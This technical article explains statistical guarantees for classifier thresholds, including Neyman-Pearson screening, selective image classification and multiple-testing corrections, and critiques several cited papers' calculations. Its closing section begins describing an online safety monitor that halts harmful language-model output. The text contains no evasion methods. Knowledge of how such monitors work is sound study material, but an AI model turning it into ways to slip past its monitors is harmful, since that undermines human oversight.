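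The paper reports accuracy, miss rates and false alarm rates for four regions at ε = 0.1, two for each kind of input. These rates determine the share of unsafe runs and both versions of the error. The joint error is between about 4.5 and 6.8 percent, so all four regions satisfy the bound that the theorem supports. For the two regions built by probabilistic scaling, it is 4.5 and 4.7 percent, close to the ε/2 that the usual choice of rank would produce. But the error among accepted inputs is between 9.6 and 11.8 percent, and in three of the four regions it exceeds the 10 percent limit given by the conditional formula.

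## Disease screening and the rate of missed cases

A doctor using a screening test wants to know what share of ill patients it will miss. A bound on the joint error, like the one for vehicle platoons, doesn't give this share directly, because the share also depends on how common the disease is. Carlevaro and colleagues took a public collection of 5,856 chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia", trained a small neural network, and used probabilistic scaling to set its threshold for ε = 0.01. Their theorem bounds the probability that an image both shows pneumonia and is classified as normal. But in discussing the results, they write that at most 1 percent of the pneumonia images are still labelled normal, which is a claim about the miss rate.

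### From joint error to miss rate

If a share π of patients is ill, the joint error is π times the miss rate. A joint error of at most ε therefore guarantees only that

miss rate ≤ ε/π.

Suppose that 40 percent of the patients sent for an X-ray have pneumonia. Out of 1,000 patients, 400 are ill, and ε = 0.01 allows the classifier to miss ten of them, or 2.5 percent. That is two and a half times ε but may still be acceptable. If the disease instead affects one person in 200, five of 1,000 people are ill. The same guarantee allows ten missed cases, so a classifier that never raises an alarm would satisfy it, as with rare collisions.

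A smaller ε solves the problem in principle. To limit the miss rate to 5 percent for the rare disease, the joint error has to stay below 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025. At δ = 0.05, this requires 11,982 calibration examples without an error, about 60 of them from ill people. The other 11,900 or so provide almost no information except about how rare the disease is.

The X-ray experiment also has no stated δ. Carlevaro and colleagues report ε but not the size of the calibration set. Their formula with the factor 7.47 requires about 2,238 calibration images at δ = 0.05, which the collection of 5,856 images could supply. At the δ of one in a million that they used for the platoons, it requires about 10,320, more than the whole collection. Even if every image went into calibration, the formula would support a δ of only about 0.0004. With the exact binomial sum, however, 1,375 calibration images without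 an error would be enough for a δ of one in a million.

The reported results don't show how well the method worked. For the X-rays, they consist of a plot with example images and no count of missed cases. Before any adjustment, the network already missed at most 5 percent of pneumonia cases, so at a prevalence of 20 percent or less it would have met the joint bound of 1 percent with its original threshold. In a second experiment, the researchers tested an average guarantee on six image datasets, and the error was close to ε on five but far below ε on the X-rays. With continuous scores and exchangeable images, it should have been close to ε there too, so perhaps many scores were tied, or the test images were easier than the calibration images.

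### Calibrating on ill patients only

The remedy is to leave healthy people out of the calibration set. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned this into a general procedure, which they call an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. Neyman and Pearson were the statisticians whose theory of hypothesis testing limits one type of error and, within that limit, minimizes the other. In screening, the limit applies to the miss rate, and the false alarm rate is minimized.

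The algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the ill patients at random into two halves. Train the classifier on the first half together with the healthy people.
2. Compute the scores of the n ill patients in the second half, with higher scores for people who look healthier.
3. Find the largest rank r for which the binomial sum B(r−1; n, ε) is at most δ.
4. Declare a new person healthy if their score is above the r-th highest of the n scores.

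The largest permitted r gives the lowest threshold that the guarantee allows, and so the fewest false alarms.

Only the held-out ill patients count towards n. At ε = δ = 0.05 there must be at least 59 of them, however many thousands of healthy people are available. More training data of either kind improves the scores and so reduces false alarms, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee. The minimum is 29 patients for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and 45 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. (The paper prints these last two figures the wrong way round.)

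The calculation no longer uses the prevalence. A hospital can calibrate on its own patients, nearly half of whom may be ill, and the bound on the miss rate still holds in a population where one person in 200 is ill, as long as the ill people in the two groups are similar. That condition can easily fail, because hospital patients tend to have more advanced disease than people found by screening.

Another way to favour one error over the other is to give each a cost and minimize the total. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, note that with full knowledge of the data this is equivalent to setting a ceiling on one error rate, since every ceiling corresponds to some ratio of costs. They prefer a ceiling because the right costs are hard to establish, while a regulator or a bank can debate and justify a maximum error rate. Medicine has the further difficulty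 of putting a price on a missed cancer.

### Why an observed error of 5 percent is not enough

A simpler rule is to choose the threshold at which the classifier misses exactly 5 percent of the known ill patients. Tong and colleagues tested this approach on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 points split about evenly between two classes. They drew scores from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for the protected class and 2 for the other, and set the threshold in each dataset so that the observed error was at most 5 percent. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error below 5 percent.

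They also tried five-fold cross-validation, which splits the protected examples into five equal parts, measures the error on each and averages the results. Again only about half of the classifiers met the limit. Cross-validation helps when a classifier has learned its training examples too closely, but this classifier learned only the threshold, so the average over the five parts equals the error over all the examples.

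The binomial bound predicts the failure. With 500 protected examples, an observed error of 5 percent means 25 errors, so r = 26, and the true error exceeds 5 percent with a probability of about 55 percent. The observed error is an estimate with no safety margin, so it is too low about half the time. With more data, it is too low by a smaller amount, but only slightly less often.

The umbrella algorithm adds the margin. In a larger simulation, Tong and colleagues applied it to six types of classifier on two kinds of artificial data, with 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points for each kind and ε = δ = 0.05. They used half of the roughly 500 protected examples in each dataset for calibration. For n = 250, the algorithm allows six errors, and theory predicts that the true error will average 2.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points, and exceed 5 percent in 3.1 percent of datasets.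 In the simulation, the averages ranged from 2.78 to 2.82 percent and the standard deviations from 1.0 to 1.1 percentage points, and the true error exceeded 5 percent in 2.0 to 3.6 percent of datasets. These results agree closely with the theory for all six types of classifier, from logistic regression to random forests, as they should for a distribution-free result.

The false alarm rates, which have no guarantee, ranged from 19 to 45 percent.

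Because a single random split can be unlucky, Tong and colleagues also repeated the split up to 15 times and combined the resulting classifiers by majority vote. This cut violations to 0.5 percent or less and made the false alarm rate vary less from dataset to dataset, but hardly changed its average. The theorem covers only a single split, however, and a majority vote can err up to twice as often as its members do on average, so the evidence for voting comes from the simulations.

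### The price in false alarms

The two bell curves show how much a low miss rate can raise the false alarm rate. A threshold of 1, halfway between the centres, gives the fewest errors overall, with both error rates at 16 percent. Someone who knew the curves could lower the miss rate to 5 percent by raising the threshold to about 1.65, which would increase the false alarm rate to 36 percent. The umbrella algorithm sets its threshold without using the curves, so it leaves a safety margin below 5 percent. With 250 calibration examples, its miss rate averages 2.8 percent, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of roughly 46 percent. Because the classes overlap, reaching a 5 percent miss rate adds about 20 points to the false alarm rate, and the limited calibration set adds about ten more.

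Tong and colleagues measured the same trade-off on real data from 498 samples of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. Doctors had classed 176 as high risk, and the classifiers had to identify these from the activity of 43,827 genes. They repeatedly set aside a quarter of the samples for testing and compared three ways of choosing the threshold, with ε = δ = 0.1. One, the default, minimizes total errors. Another, the naive rule, sets the miss rate on the training data to 10 percent.

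| Classifier | Threshold | Average miss rate | Runs with a miss rate above 10% | Average false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized logistic regression | Default | 9.4% | 42% | 3.8% |
| | Naive | 20.5% | 94% | 1.3% |
| | Umbrella | 4.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| Random forest | Default | 12.5% | 66% | 5.7% |
| | Naive | 53.2% | 100% | 0.3% |
| | Umbrella | 5.1% | 11% | 12.9% |
| Naive Bayes | Default | 10.6% | 54% | 14.4% |
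| | Naive | 10.9% | 57% | 18.3% |
| | Umbrella | 1.9% | 4% | 76.3% |

The naive rule does far worse here than in the simulation because it measures the error on the same examples used to train the classifiers. A random forest fits its training data almost perfectly, so a threshold that misses 10 percent of the high-risk samples in training misses more than half of the new high-risk samples.

The umbrella algorithm kept the observed violation rate near or below 10 percent for all three classifiers. The random forest's 11 percent is consistent with the theorem because each test set held only about 44 high-risk samples, so the observed miss rate can exceed 10 percent when the true one doesn't. The algorithm raised logistic regression's false alarm rate by less than three percentage points compared with the default, but it made naive Bayes, which treats all genes as independent, nearly useless.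 Multiplying evidence from thousands of genes tends to push naive Bayes probabilities to almost exactly 0 or 1, so many high-risk and low-risk samples probably shared the same extreme score, and no threshold could separate them.

### Neyman–Pearson ROC bands

Before fixing ε, a hospital may want to see how each choice would affect the rate of false alarms. This is usually done with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows both error rates for every possible threshold. But an ordinary ROC curve plots observed error rates, which can be lower than the true ones. When Tong and colleagues picked the point on such a curve with an observed error of just under 5 percent on separate test data, about 30 percent of the resulting classifiers had a true error above 5 percent.

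Their alternative replaces the observed errors with bounds and requires held-out examples from both classes. Each held-out ill patient's score serves as a possible threshold. For each threshold, the horizontal position is the smallest ε that the binomial sum supports at the chosen δ. The method then uses the held-out healthy people to calculate lower and upper limits on the share of healthy people whom the classifier correctly declares healthy. These limits form a vertical segment that contains the true share with probability at least 1−2δ. Joining the ends of the segments gives a band.

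If one classifier's entire band lies above another's at the desired ε, the first is the better choice at that ε. In the neuroblastoma data, logistic regression's band lay above naive Bayes's at most values of ε but overlapped the random forest's at every value, so these data were not enough to tell which of those two was better.

Tong and colleagues also used the bands on a problem with very few cases. The Early Warning Project collects data on countries at risk of mass killings by the state. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations were followed by the start of a mass killing in the next year. A random forest did best of three classifiers. Based on its band, ε = 0.2 at δ = 0.1 would suit a user who could accept a false alarm rate of up to 40 percent.

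This guarantee is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, observations from the same country in different years are unlikely to be independent, and Tong and colleagues name the assumption of independence within each class as a limitation of their method. Second, a user who picks an attractive point on the band has chosen the rank after seeing the data, and correcting for this with a union bound makes the bound on the miss rate considerably looser. With half of the 60 cases used for calibration and two misses tolerated, the bound at δ = 0.1 is 17 percent if the rank was fixed beforehand, and about 29 percent if the user could choose among all 30 ranks.

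### When there are too few cases

Dangerous diseases are often rare, so the class that needs protection often has the fewest examples. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, raised this problem with the umbrella algorithm, which two of them helped develop. A well-known lung cancer dataset has 181 patients, of whom 31 have mesothelioma. To limit the miss rate for mesothelioma to 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, the algorithm needs 59 held-out cases, almost twice as many as the dataset contains. If all 31 were used for calibration, the lowest miss rate it could guarantee with the same confidence would be 9.2 percent, and no cases would be left for training.

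The paper's method adds the assumption that the measurements in each class follow a multivariate bell curve and that both curves have the same shape. The scores of ill patients from a linear classifier then follow an ordinary bell curve, and the threshold for ε = 0.05 lies 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. The true mean and standard deviation are unknown, so the method replaces each with a cautious upper limit. Since the assumed curve describes even scores that nobody has observed, the method does not need at least 59 cases. However, the guarantee is no longer distribution-free. It also holds only once the training sample is large enough, and according to the paper, nobody can check this condition.

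With three measurements per patient, the method met its guarantee. In simulations with only 20 protected examples and ε = δ = 0.1, it produced a valid classifier when the umbrella algorithm could not. With many measurements, however, the bound on the standard deviation becomes loose. In a simulation with 2,000 measurements and 300 protected examples, the new threshold never violated the error limit in 1,000 repetitions, but it raised false alarms on 82 percent of the harmless cases. The umbrella algorithm, with the same linear scores, had a false alarm rate of 25 percent and violated the limit in 7 percent of repetitions, within the permitted 10 percent. The simulated data followed bell curves, as the method assumes, so a false assumption can't explain the difference. The parametric method therefore works well for a few cases with a few measurements each, but much less well for genetic data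 like the lung cancer set, which has 12,533 measurements per patient.

A second proposal by Tong, Xia and colleagues keeps the distribution-free threshold but doesn't always hold out half of the cases. The developer tries nine proportions from 10 to 90 percent and keeps the one with the lowest false alarm rate in cross-validation. With 100 protected examples, this clearly reduced false alarms. But a split may give few false alarms only because its threshold happens to be too low. Tong, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the split afresh for every dataset breaks the guarantee, and they treat the proportion as fixed once one dataset has determined it. A hospital with a single dataset would have to use it both to choose the proportion and to set the threshold. A union bound over the nine proportions would preserve the guarantee but raise the minimum from 59 held-out cases to 102.

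The remaining option is to accept a weaker guarantee. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, combined the umbrella algorithm with neural networks that classify molecules by their structure. In one dataset, 125 of the 188 compounds are strongly mutagenic (they damage genetic material). The network alone missed 9.9 percent of these. For ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm would need 99 held-out mutagenic compounds, but holding out half of the 125 gives only 62. The researchers therefore set δ to 0.4 or 0.5, which allows up to a 40 or 50 percent chance that the true miss rate exceeds ε.

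At δ = 0.5, the guarantee may fail for up to half of calibration sets. The naive rule failed about as often in the simulation with the bell curves, and Liu and colleagues themselves criticize methods that control only the average error because such methods exceed the limit about half the time. Even the weak guarantee at ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.4 raised the false alarm rate from 19 to 85 percent, and the observed miss rate exceeded 3 percent in 40 percent of the runs.

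On a second dataset, of possible anti-inflammatory drugs, they set ε to 0.01 and found that raising δ from 0.3 to 0.5 made almost no difference. The binomial sum explains why. With the 182 calibration compounds they mention, the chance of failure is 16 percent if the threshold allows no errors and 46 percent if it allows one. No value between these is possible, so δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.4 give the same threshold. The false alarm rate was about 95 percent at both settings.

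These results partly support the objection, but the problem is that there are too few examples to justify a strict limit, not that the bound is flawed. A developer can collect more cases, add assumptions or accept a larger ε. For a screening test, a well-supported limit of 10 percent is probably more useful than a limit of 3 percent that may fail half the time.

### More than one error to limit

Many diagnoses involve more than two classes. Tong and colleagues sketched an extension to three classes (a dangerous cancer, a less dangerous cancer and a benign tumour), with one threshold for each cancer. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package for R, implements a related method for any number of classes ordered by severity. It limits the probability of placing a patient in too mild a class, with a separate ε and δ for each class except the mildest. Each limit relies on held-out patients from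 its own class, so each of these classes needs enough cases.

Other extensions relax the assumptions about the data. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) covers the case where both classes have changed since the older data were collected. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) deals with wrong labels, which can make the umbrella algorithm too conservative.

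Fan and colleagues add a fairness condition. In their example, a bank limits the share of future defaulters who receive loans, and it must also reject creditworthy applicants at nearly equal rates in two social groups. Their algorithm chooses a separate threshold for each group from ranked calibration scores, so that both limits hold with high probability. Any loss of efficiency means that the bank rejects more creditworthy applicants, while the limit on bad loans still holds.

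None of these methods bounds the false alarm rate. If the classes overlap too much, no classifier that has to label everyone can keep both error rates low. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, therefore let the classifier leave some cases undecided. It declares people ill if they score below a lower threshold and healthy if they score above an upper one, and it refers everyone in between for further examination. Both error rates then count only people who receive a decision. The miss rate, for example, becomes the share declared healthy among ill people who receive a decision.

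Calibration is harder with two thresholds, because there are very many possible pairs and a union bound over all of them would be very loose. Rava and Gang avoid the union bound by linking every pair in a class to a single random sequence of right and wrong decisions. They calculate the exact probability that this sequence looks better than it should at any point, and that one probability covers all the pairs at once. With probability at least 1−δ, both error rates are then within their limits. Like the umbrella algorithm's bound, this guarantee still holds if the disease becomes more or less common, since each error rate concerns only one class.

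One of their simulations used two bell curves with the same overlap as in Tong and colleagues' simulation. If the classifier has to label everyone, it cannot get both error rates below 16 percent. With 500 calibration examples per class, a limit of 10 percent on each error rate and δ = 0.05, the new method left 42 percent of cases undecided on average. Someone who knew the true curves would have needed to leave only 19 percent undecided. Across all the degrees of overlap they tried, at least one error rate exceeded its limit in no more than 0.5 percent of repetitions, so the method is considerably more cautious than δ requires.

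Rava and Gang also used data on 6,172 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. The umbrella algorithm kept the share of non-reoffenders it labelled as reoffenders below 25 percent in most runs, but it labelled far more than 25 percent of reoffenders as non-reoffenders. With 4,000 people in the calibration set, the new method held both error rates to 25 percent by leaving 64 percent of people unclassified. It left 36 percent unclassified when the limit was 30 percent, and 96 percent when the limit was 20 percent.

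## Image classifiers that may decline to answer

A selective classifier answers only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the input to a person or another system. The idea dates from work on character recognition in the 1950s. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to modern image classifiers, with a guarantee stated in terms of ε and δ. Here ε limits the error among accepted inputs, which the platoon theorem does not bound. The method aims to classify as many images as possible within that limit.

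### Counting only the accepted images

The binomial bound still holds if the threshold is fixed in advance. Dong and Shinnou (2026) prove this in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Each calibration example is declined, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. Given the number of accepted examples, the number wrong among them is distributed like the number of heads in that many coin tosses, with the probability of heads equal to the true error rate among accepted inputs. The Clopper–Pearson limit therefore applies, with the number of accepted examples in place of n. Because the guarantee holds for every possible number accepted, it also holds overall.

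The developer can't directly choose how many calibration images count. If a classifier accepts a tenth of its inputs, only about 500 of 5,000 calibration images do. For this reason, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which applies abstention to scientific claims, notes that error estimates become unstable when a classifier accepts very few inputs.

Choosing the threshold from the data is harder. Raising the threshold never raises the joint error, because it only removes accepted images. The error rate among accepted images can rise or fall, because a higher threshold can reduce both the number of errors and the number of accepted images. Suppose a classifier accepts 100 images and gets 4 wrong. If a higher threshold removes 50 images that were all classified correctly, the error rate doubles from 4 to 8 percent. No single ranked calibration score marks the point where this error rate crosses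 ε, so the developer has to try several thresholds and account for this in the guarantee.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search

The algorithm, called Selection with Guaranteed Risk, takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target ε, a δ and n calibration images.

1. Sort the images by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the confidence of the middle image in the current search range, which at first is the whole list.
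3. Count the accepted images and the errors among them, and compute the Clopper–Pearson limit with δ/k in place of δ, where k is log₂ n, rounded up.
4. If the limit is below ε, continue in the half of the range with lower thresholds, to accept more images. Otherwise continue in the half with higher thresholds.
5. After k steps, return the last threshold and its limit.

With 25,000 images, k is 15. The guarantee applies to the limit the algorithm returns, which should be close to ε but can be far from it if the confidence score ranks images badly.

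Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used about 25,000 images for calibration and as many for testing, with δ = 0.001. The confidence score was the classifier's largest class output. These are the results for ResNet-50, a standard network of the time:

| Target ε | Error on accepted calibration images | Reported bound | Error on accepted test images | Share of test images answered |
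|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.61% | 1.99% | 1.64% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 4.62% | 5.00% | 4.74% | 48.8% |
| 10% | 9.65% | 10.00% | 9.88% | 65.0% |
| 15% | 14.66% | 15.00% | 14.75% | 76.8% |
| 20% | 19.37% | 20.00% | 19.55% | 86.8% |
| 25% | 24.41% | 25.00% | 24.51% | 96.1% |

VGG-16, a weaker network, answered 42.8 percent of the images at ε = 5 percent, compared with 48.8 percent for ResNet-50. The best-known result used an easier test, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's top five choices. On that test, ResNet-50 answered 59 percent of the images at a target of 2 percent. All 26 test errors reported for ImageNet were below their targets.

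The bounds in the table are nevertheless too low for the stated δ. At ε = 5 percent, ResNet-50 accepted about 12,265 calibration images and got about 567 wrong. If the true error were 5 percent, the chance of seeing that few errors would be about 3 percent, but the algorithm allows each step a chance of only 0.001/15, or about 0.007 percent. The correct bound is about 5.4 percent. In every row, the gap between the observed error and the bound is close to (1 − observed error) divided by a power of two. A numerical solver that repeatedly halves an interval would produce this pattern if it stopped too early, which is probably what happened.

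The proof also has a gap, because it treats the 15 thresholds as fixed in advance even though each step depends on the errors found in earlier steps. A union bound has to count every threshold the search could have reached, as with the platoon classifiers. Here that is nearly all 25,000, which raises the limit in the example to about 5.7 percent. The increase is small for a calibration set of this size, but the original version remains in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the algorithm to identifying molecules from mass spectra, divides δ only by the number of steps.

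### What goes wrong without a correction

Suppose a classifier's confidence scores are unrelated to its errors, so that its error rate among accepted images is just above 5 percent at every threshold. The developer wants ε = δ = 0.05 and checks three thresholds, which accept the 59, 93 and 124 most confident calibration images. To pass, these sets can contain at most zero, one and two errors respectively. Each check alone wrongly passes with probability at most 5 percent. But the developer keeps any threshold that passes, and the probability that at least one does is 9.3 percent.

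The probability of a false pass stays below the sum of 15 percent because the three groups of images overlap. With ten unrelated classifiers that each wrongly pass 5 percent of the time, the probability that at least one passes is 40 percent. Overlap slows this growth, but if every calibration score is a candidate and the calibration set keeps growing, the probability of a false pass still approaches 100 percent, because a running error rate eventually falls any fixed number of standard deviations below its true value.

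### Testing each threshold as a hypothesis

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the search for a threshold as multiple hypothesis testing. The developer lists the candidate thresholds in advance and tests, for each one, the hypothesis that its true error exceeds ε. Rejecting that hypothesis certifies the threshold.

Each hypothesis is tested with a p-value. If the classifier accepts a images and gets k of them wrong, the p-value is the probability of k or fewer errors if the true error were exactly ε, which is the same binomial sum as before, B(k; a, ε). Any correction for multiple tests will do if it keeps the probability of certifying one or more bad thresholds at or below δ. The developer can then choose any certified threshold, usually the one that accepts the most images.

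The simplest correction is the union bound, or Bonferroni correction. With m thresholds, it certifies those with a p-value of at most δ/m. *SIFT* (2026), which checks whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, uses the same rule for its own thresholds.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ by testing the thresholds in order, each at the full δ. The developer chooses the order before seeing the calibration data, usually from the highest threshold to the lowest. The procedure stops at the first failure and certifies only the thresholds that have already passed. If any thresholds are bad, the procedure can certify one only if the first bad threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. In the example with the worthless scores, the group of 59 images comes first and wrongly passes 4.8 percent of the time. If it fails, the developer does not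 test the other two groups.

The order matters, though, because an early failure ends the search. High thresholds accept few images, so even a good classifier can fail there by bad luck. With a true error of 2 percent, the 59 most confident images are all classified correctly only 30 percent of the time. In the other 70 percent of cases, the procedure certifies no threshold, even though a lower one might have passed easily. One remedy is to start at several points in the order and divide δ among them.

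Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.1. In each of 100 random splits, they used 5,000 images for calibration and 45,000 for validation. They considered thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and dropped any that accepted fewer than 25 images. Across their experiments, fixed-sequence testing performed much better than Bonferroni, while a general bound that covers all thresholds at once performed poorly.

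Fixed-sequence testing can certify a threshold at a higher observed error than Bonferroni can. Suppose the classifier accepts 77 percent of the calibration images, as ResNet-50 did at this error level in the earlier experiment. That is 3,850 images. Bonferroni divides δ by about 1,000, so the observed error must be 12.9 percent or less to certify a true error of at most 15 percent. Fixed-sequence testing allows an observed error of up to 14.2 percent, provided that all the higher thresholds passed too.

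Neither correction controls how the errors are distributed across images. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that all of the errors may occur in one class of object or under one kind of lighting while the average error over accepted images stays within ε.

### The price of searching

Suppose a classifier accepts 1,000 calibration images at some threshold and gets 38 of them wrong, and δ is 0.05. The error guarantee that follows from these counts depends on how many thresholds the developer searched. The table uses the Bonferroni correction to account for this search.

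| Thresholds searched | δ for each | Limit on the true error, given 38 errors in 1,000 | Errors allowed in 1,000 for ε = 5% | Accepted images needed for ε = 5%, with no errors | Accepted images needed for ε = 5%, with 3.8% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.95% | 38 | 59 | about 930 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 5.6% | 32 | 104 | about 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 6.7% | 24 | 194 | about 4,700 |

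Searching 1,000 thresholds instead of one raises the limit by less than two percentage points, because the limit rises slowly as δ shrinks. To hold ε at 5 percent, however, the developer needs about three times as many accepted images if there are no errors, and about five times as many if the observed error is 3.8 percent, because that is already close to ε. A fine grid is therefore rarely worthwhile when calibration images are scarce, and ten well-spaced thresholds usually include one close to the best.

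With a small calibration set, the correction can prevent any guarantee. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts a language model's answer to a mathematics problem only if Lean, a proof-checking language, supports it strongly enough. The system had 125 combinations of thresholds and 151 calibration problems, with ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.05. The Bonferroni correction gives each combination a δ of 0.0004, so each needs at least 49 accepted answers, even if none is wrong. Lean proved an answer for only 28 percent of the problems, or about 42 of the 151, so the corrected search certified no combination in any of 20 random splits of the data.

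The researchers then chose the combination on separate development data and used the calibration set once, to test that single choice at the full δ. This requires only 19 accepted answers with no errors, or 30 with one error, and it succeeded in 12 of the 20 splits. A better program for translating problems into Lean raised the share with a proof to 79 percent, and then even the Bonferroni search succeeded in 17 of 20. Splitting the data is a good choice when there are many candidates with no natural order and enough examples remain for calibration.

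### When the correction is unnecessary

The ranked threshold in the binomial bound is also chosen from the calibration scores, but it needs no correction because the proof compares it with a single fixed score. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) applies the same argument to any error that changes continuously and can only fall as a setting becomes stricter, such as the joint error or the miss rate. Its rule accepts a setting only if the upper limits for that setting and all stricter ones are below ε. The rule can therefore choose a setting with an error above ε only if it also accepts the stricter setting where the error equals ε. This requires the upper limit there to be below the true error, which happens with probability at most δ, so only that one bound has to hold, however many settings the developer examines.

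The guarantee would no longer be distribution-free if it assumed that confidence scores rank images well enough for the error among accepted images never to rise as the threshold gets stricter. This assumption would also not be enough by itself. It holds in the example with the worthless scores, where the true error is the same at every threshold, but the uncorrected search still fails 9.3 percent of the time because it accepts a low threshold even after a higher one has failed. The search must therefore accept a threshold only if all stricter ones also pass. For the joint error, whenever one threshold passes, all stricter ones pass automatically, because the number of calibration errors cannot increase as the threshold rises, while n stays the same.

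Dong and Shinnou's paper on question answering shows how easy this is to overlook. Their theorem is correct and divides δ among a fixed list of thresholds. But their printed algorithm tests every calibration score as a threshold at the full δ and keeps the loosest one that passes, without stopping at the first failure. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, arguing that the error is nearly monotone, but without the stopping rule it is the uncorrected search described above.

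Their experiments can't show whether the guarantee still holds, because they report the average error over 100 splits, while δ limits the share of splits with error above ε. For a target of 10 percent, the average error with the exact binomial limit was typically about 9 percent. With the language model Vicuna-13B and a target of 5 percent, the algorithm found a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5 percent. Even a correct procedure could produce this result, because the guarantee is only that at most a fraction δ of all calibration sets lead to a bad threshold, and sets that lead to no threshold count as successes. When few sets lead to a threshold, the thresholds that pass may have done so mostly by luck.

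### A joint certificate for error, acceptance and usefulness

A classifier can meet an error bound and still answer too rarely to be useful. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) gives three guarantees that hold together with probability at least 1−δ: the error among accepted inputs is at most ε, the share of inputs accepted is at least a chosen minimum, and the system's usefulness is at least a stated value. Usefulness is the average value of the accepted answers minus a penalty for declining the rest. Both this method and the nearest earlier one, *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025), set two thresholds together, but the earlier method gives no lower limit on usefulness and requires an error that falls steadily with one of the thresholds.

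The certificate covers a fixed list of m pairs of thresholds. In each pair, one threshold determines whether the classifier answers, and the other controls the answer, for example how many classes it includes. Errors may be partial, measured, for example, as the share of wrongly labelled pixels in an image.

Yu and Liu avoid dividing by the random number of accepted inputs by giving each accepted input a value equal to its error minus ε and each declined input the value 0. If the average of these values over all inputs is at most 0, the error among accepted inputs is at most ε. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) uses the same rearrangement for an average guarantee. Yu and Liu bound the average with an inequality that is tighter when the values vary less. They add a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the share accepted and a similar bound on usefulness, and divide δ among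 all the bounds and all m pairs. The method picks the pair with the highest guaranteed usefulness among those that pass. If none passes, it reports that no certificate is possible.

On ImageNet, with ε = δ = 0.05, 35 pairs and a minimum acceptance of 1 percent, the theorem requires about 32,000 calibration images, and Yu and Liu used 33,000. The highest share of images they could certify as accepted was 27.5 percent for ResNet-50, 80.5 percent for ResNet-101 and 82.9 percent for ResNet-152. These shares cannot be compared with Geifman and El-Yaniv's, because an answer here may contain several classes.

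A textbook bound based on Hoeffding's inequality certified nothing, but it was a weak competitor because it divides by the minimum acceptance of 1 percent, which makes its margin larger than the largest possible error. A version that divides by the observed acceptance instead reached the same three maximum shares as the new method. However, the new method certified more of the pairs, 21 against 7 for ResNet-50 and 33 against 27 for the other two networks.

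The exact binomial bound is probably better when each answer is either right or wrong. A developer can bound the error and the share accepted with two binomial limits per pair, each at δ/(2m). With m = 35 pairs and ε = δ = 0.05, this requires 142 accepted images without an error, while Yu and Liu's inequality requires more than 600. Their method is more valuable for partial errors, to which the binomial sum doesn't apply.

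Their experiments with image segmentation, where a program labels every pixel, gave mixed results. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they used 4,000 calibration images, set ε, δ and the minimum acceptance to 10 percent, and measured the share of wrong pixels. The method found a certificate in 29 of 30 random splits, with a median certified acceptance of 22.1 percent, while the Hoeffding bounds certified nothing. On ADE20K, another collection, they counted each image as either right or wrong and had only 1,500 calibration images. A Hoeffding bound did better by 4.3 percentage points with one network and by 10.7 with another. The theorem would have required about 2,700 images, so the ADE20K results carry no guarantee.

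In one set of simulations with δ = 0.1, none of the 150 certificates violated its limits, which suggests that the method is conservative. This no longer holds if the calibration data leak into earlier stages. When Yu and Liu deliberately allowed such leakage in 1,000 trials, 24.8 percent of the resulting certificates were false, compared with none when the data were kept separate.

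## Alarms on language model output

A language model produces its answer in pieces, which may be word fragments, steps in a calculation or turns in a conversation. A monitor meant to stop a harmful answer early therefore has to decide again after every piece, whereas an image classifier decides once, when it has the whole image. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple monitor of this kind. A second model, the verifier, scores the output so far, with higher scores for output that looks safer. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold λ. The operator can then halt the answer, run a stronger check or ask a person to review it.

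Most of the paper's results concern the false alarm rate, the share of safe outputs that set off the alarm. Bounding this rate keeps the model useful by limiting how often the alarm interrupts safe answers, but it does not limit harm. An appendix bounds the miss rate, the share of unsafe outputs that do not set off the alarm.

### One error per output

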